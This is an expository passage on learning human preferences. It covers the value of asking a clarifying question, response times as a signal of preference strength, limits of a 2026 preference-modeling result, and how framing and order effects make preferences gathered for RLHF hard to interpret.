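The lunch adviser could ask one more question instead of using any of the decision rules. If hurried and relaxed days are equally common, always choosing the sandwich shop gives an average utility of 5.5. If the adviser first asks whether the person is in a hurry, it can choose the sandwich shop or the restaurant accordingly, which raises the average by 2.5, to 8. Asking whether the person prefers the noodle bar to the canteen would add nothing, because both utility functions rank those two the same way.

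A learner can also ask how strong a preference is or record how long people take to answer, since quick choices often indicate strong preferences. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, say that a language model can't adapt to a new person from yes-or-no comparisons alone, and that adding response times solves the problem. Their proof of the first claim covers only a very simple one-layer model. They also assume that the person follows the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward depends linearly on known features. Under those assumptions, standard logistic regression can recover the reward from enough varied comparisons, though response times may still reduce the number needed.

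Collecting more answers won't help if people form their preferences in response to the questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on Paul Slovic's argument that people often construct a preference when asked for one. Someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time may have a weak preference for A that depends on legitimate considerations. But they may also have no preference, or be responding to something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. For example, someone who always picks the first option will choose A 75% of the time if A is listed first 75% of the time.

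The learner can detect the last problem by reversing the order. Other effects are harder to remove, because every question has to be asked in some form. If someone chooses one of the £12 and £50 bets but puts a higher price on the other, asking for both a choice and prices reveals the conflict but doesn't resolve it.

An adviser could show the person both answers and ask them to reconsider. This gives them a chance to correct a mistake, but the adviser's explanation of the conflict is another frame. Someone who first hears "you chose the safer bet" may settle on a different answer from someone who first hears "you put a higher price on the riskier one". If people's final answers depend on which explanation they hear first, the learner has reason to leave the two bets unranked. Factual questions, such as whether the person is in a hurry, carry less of this risk.
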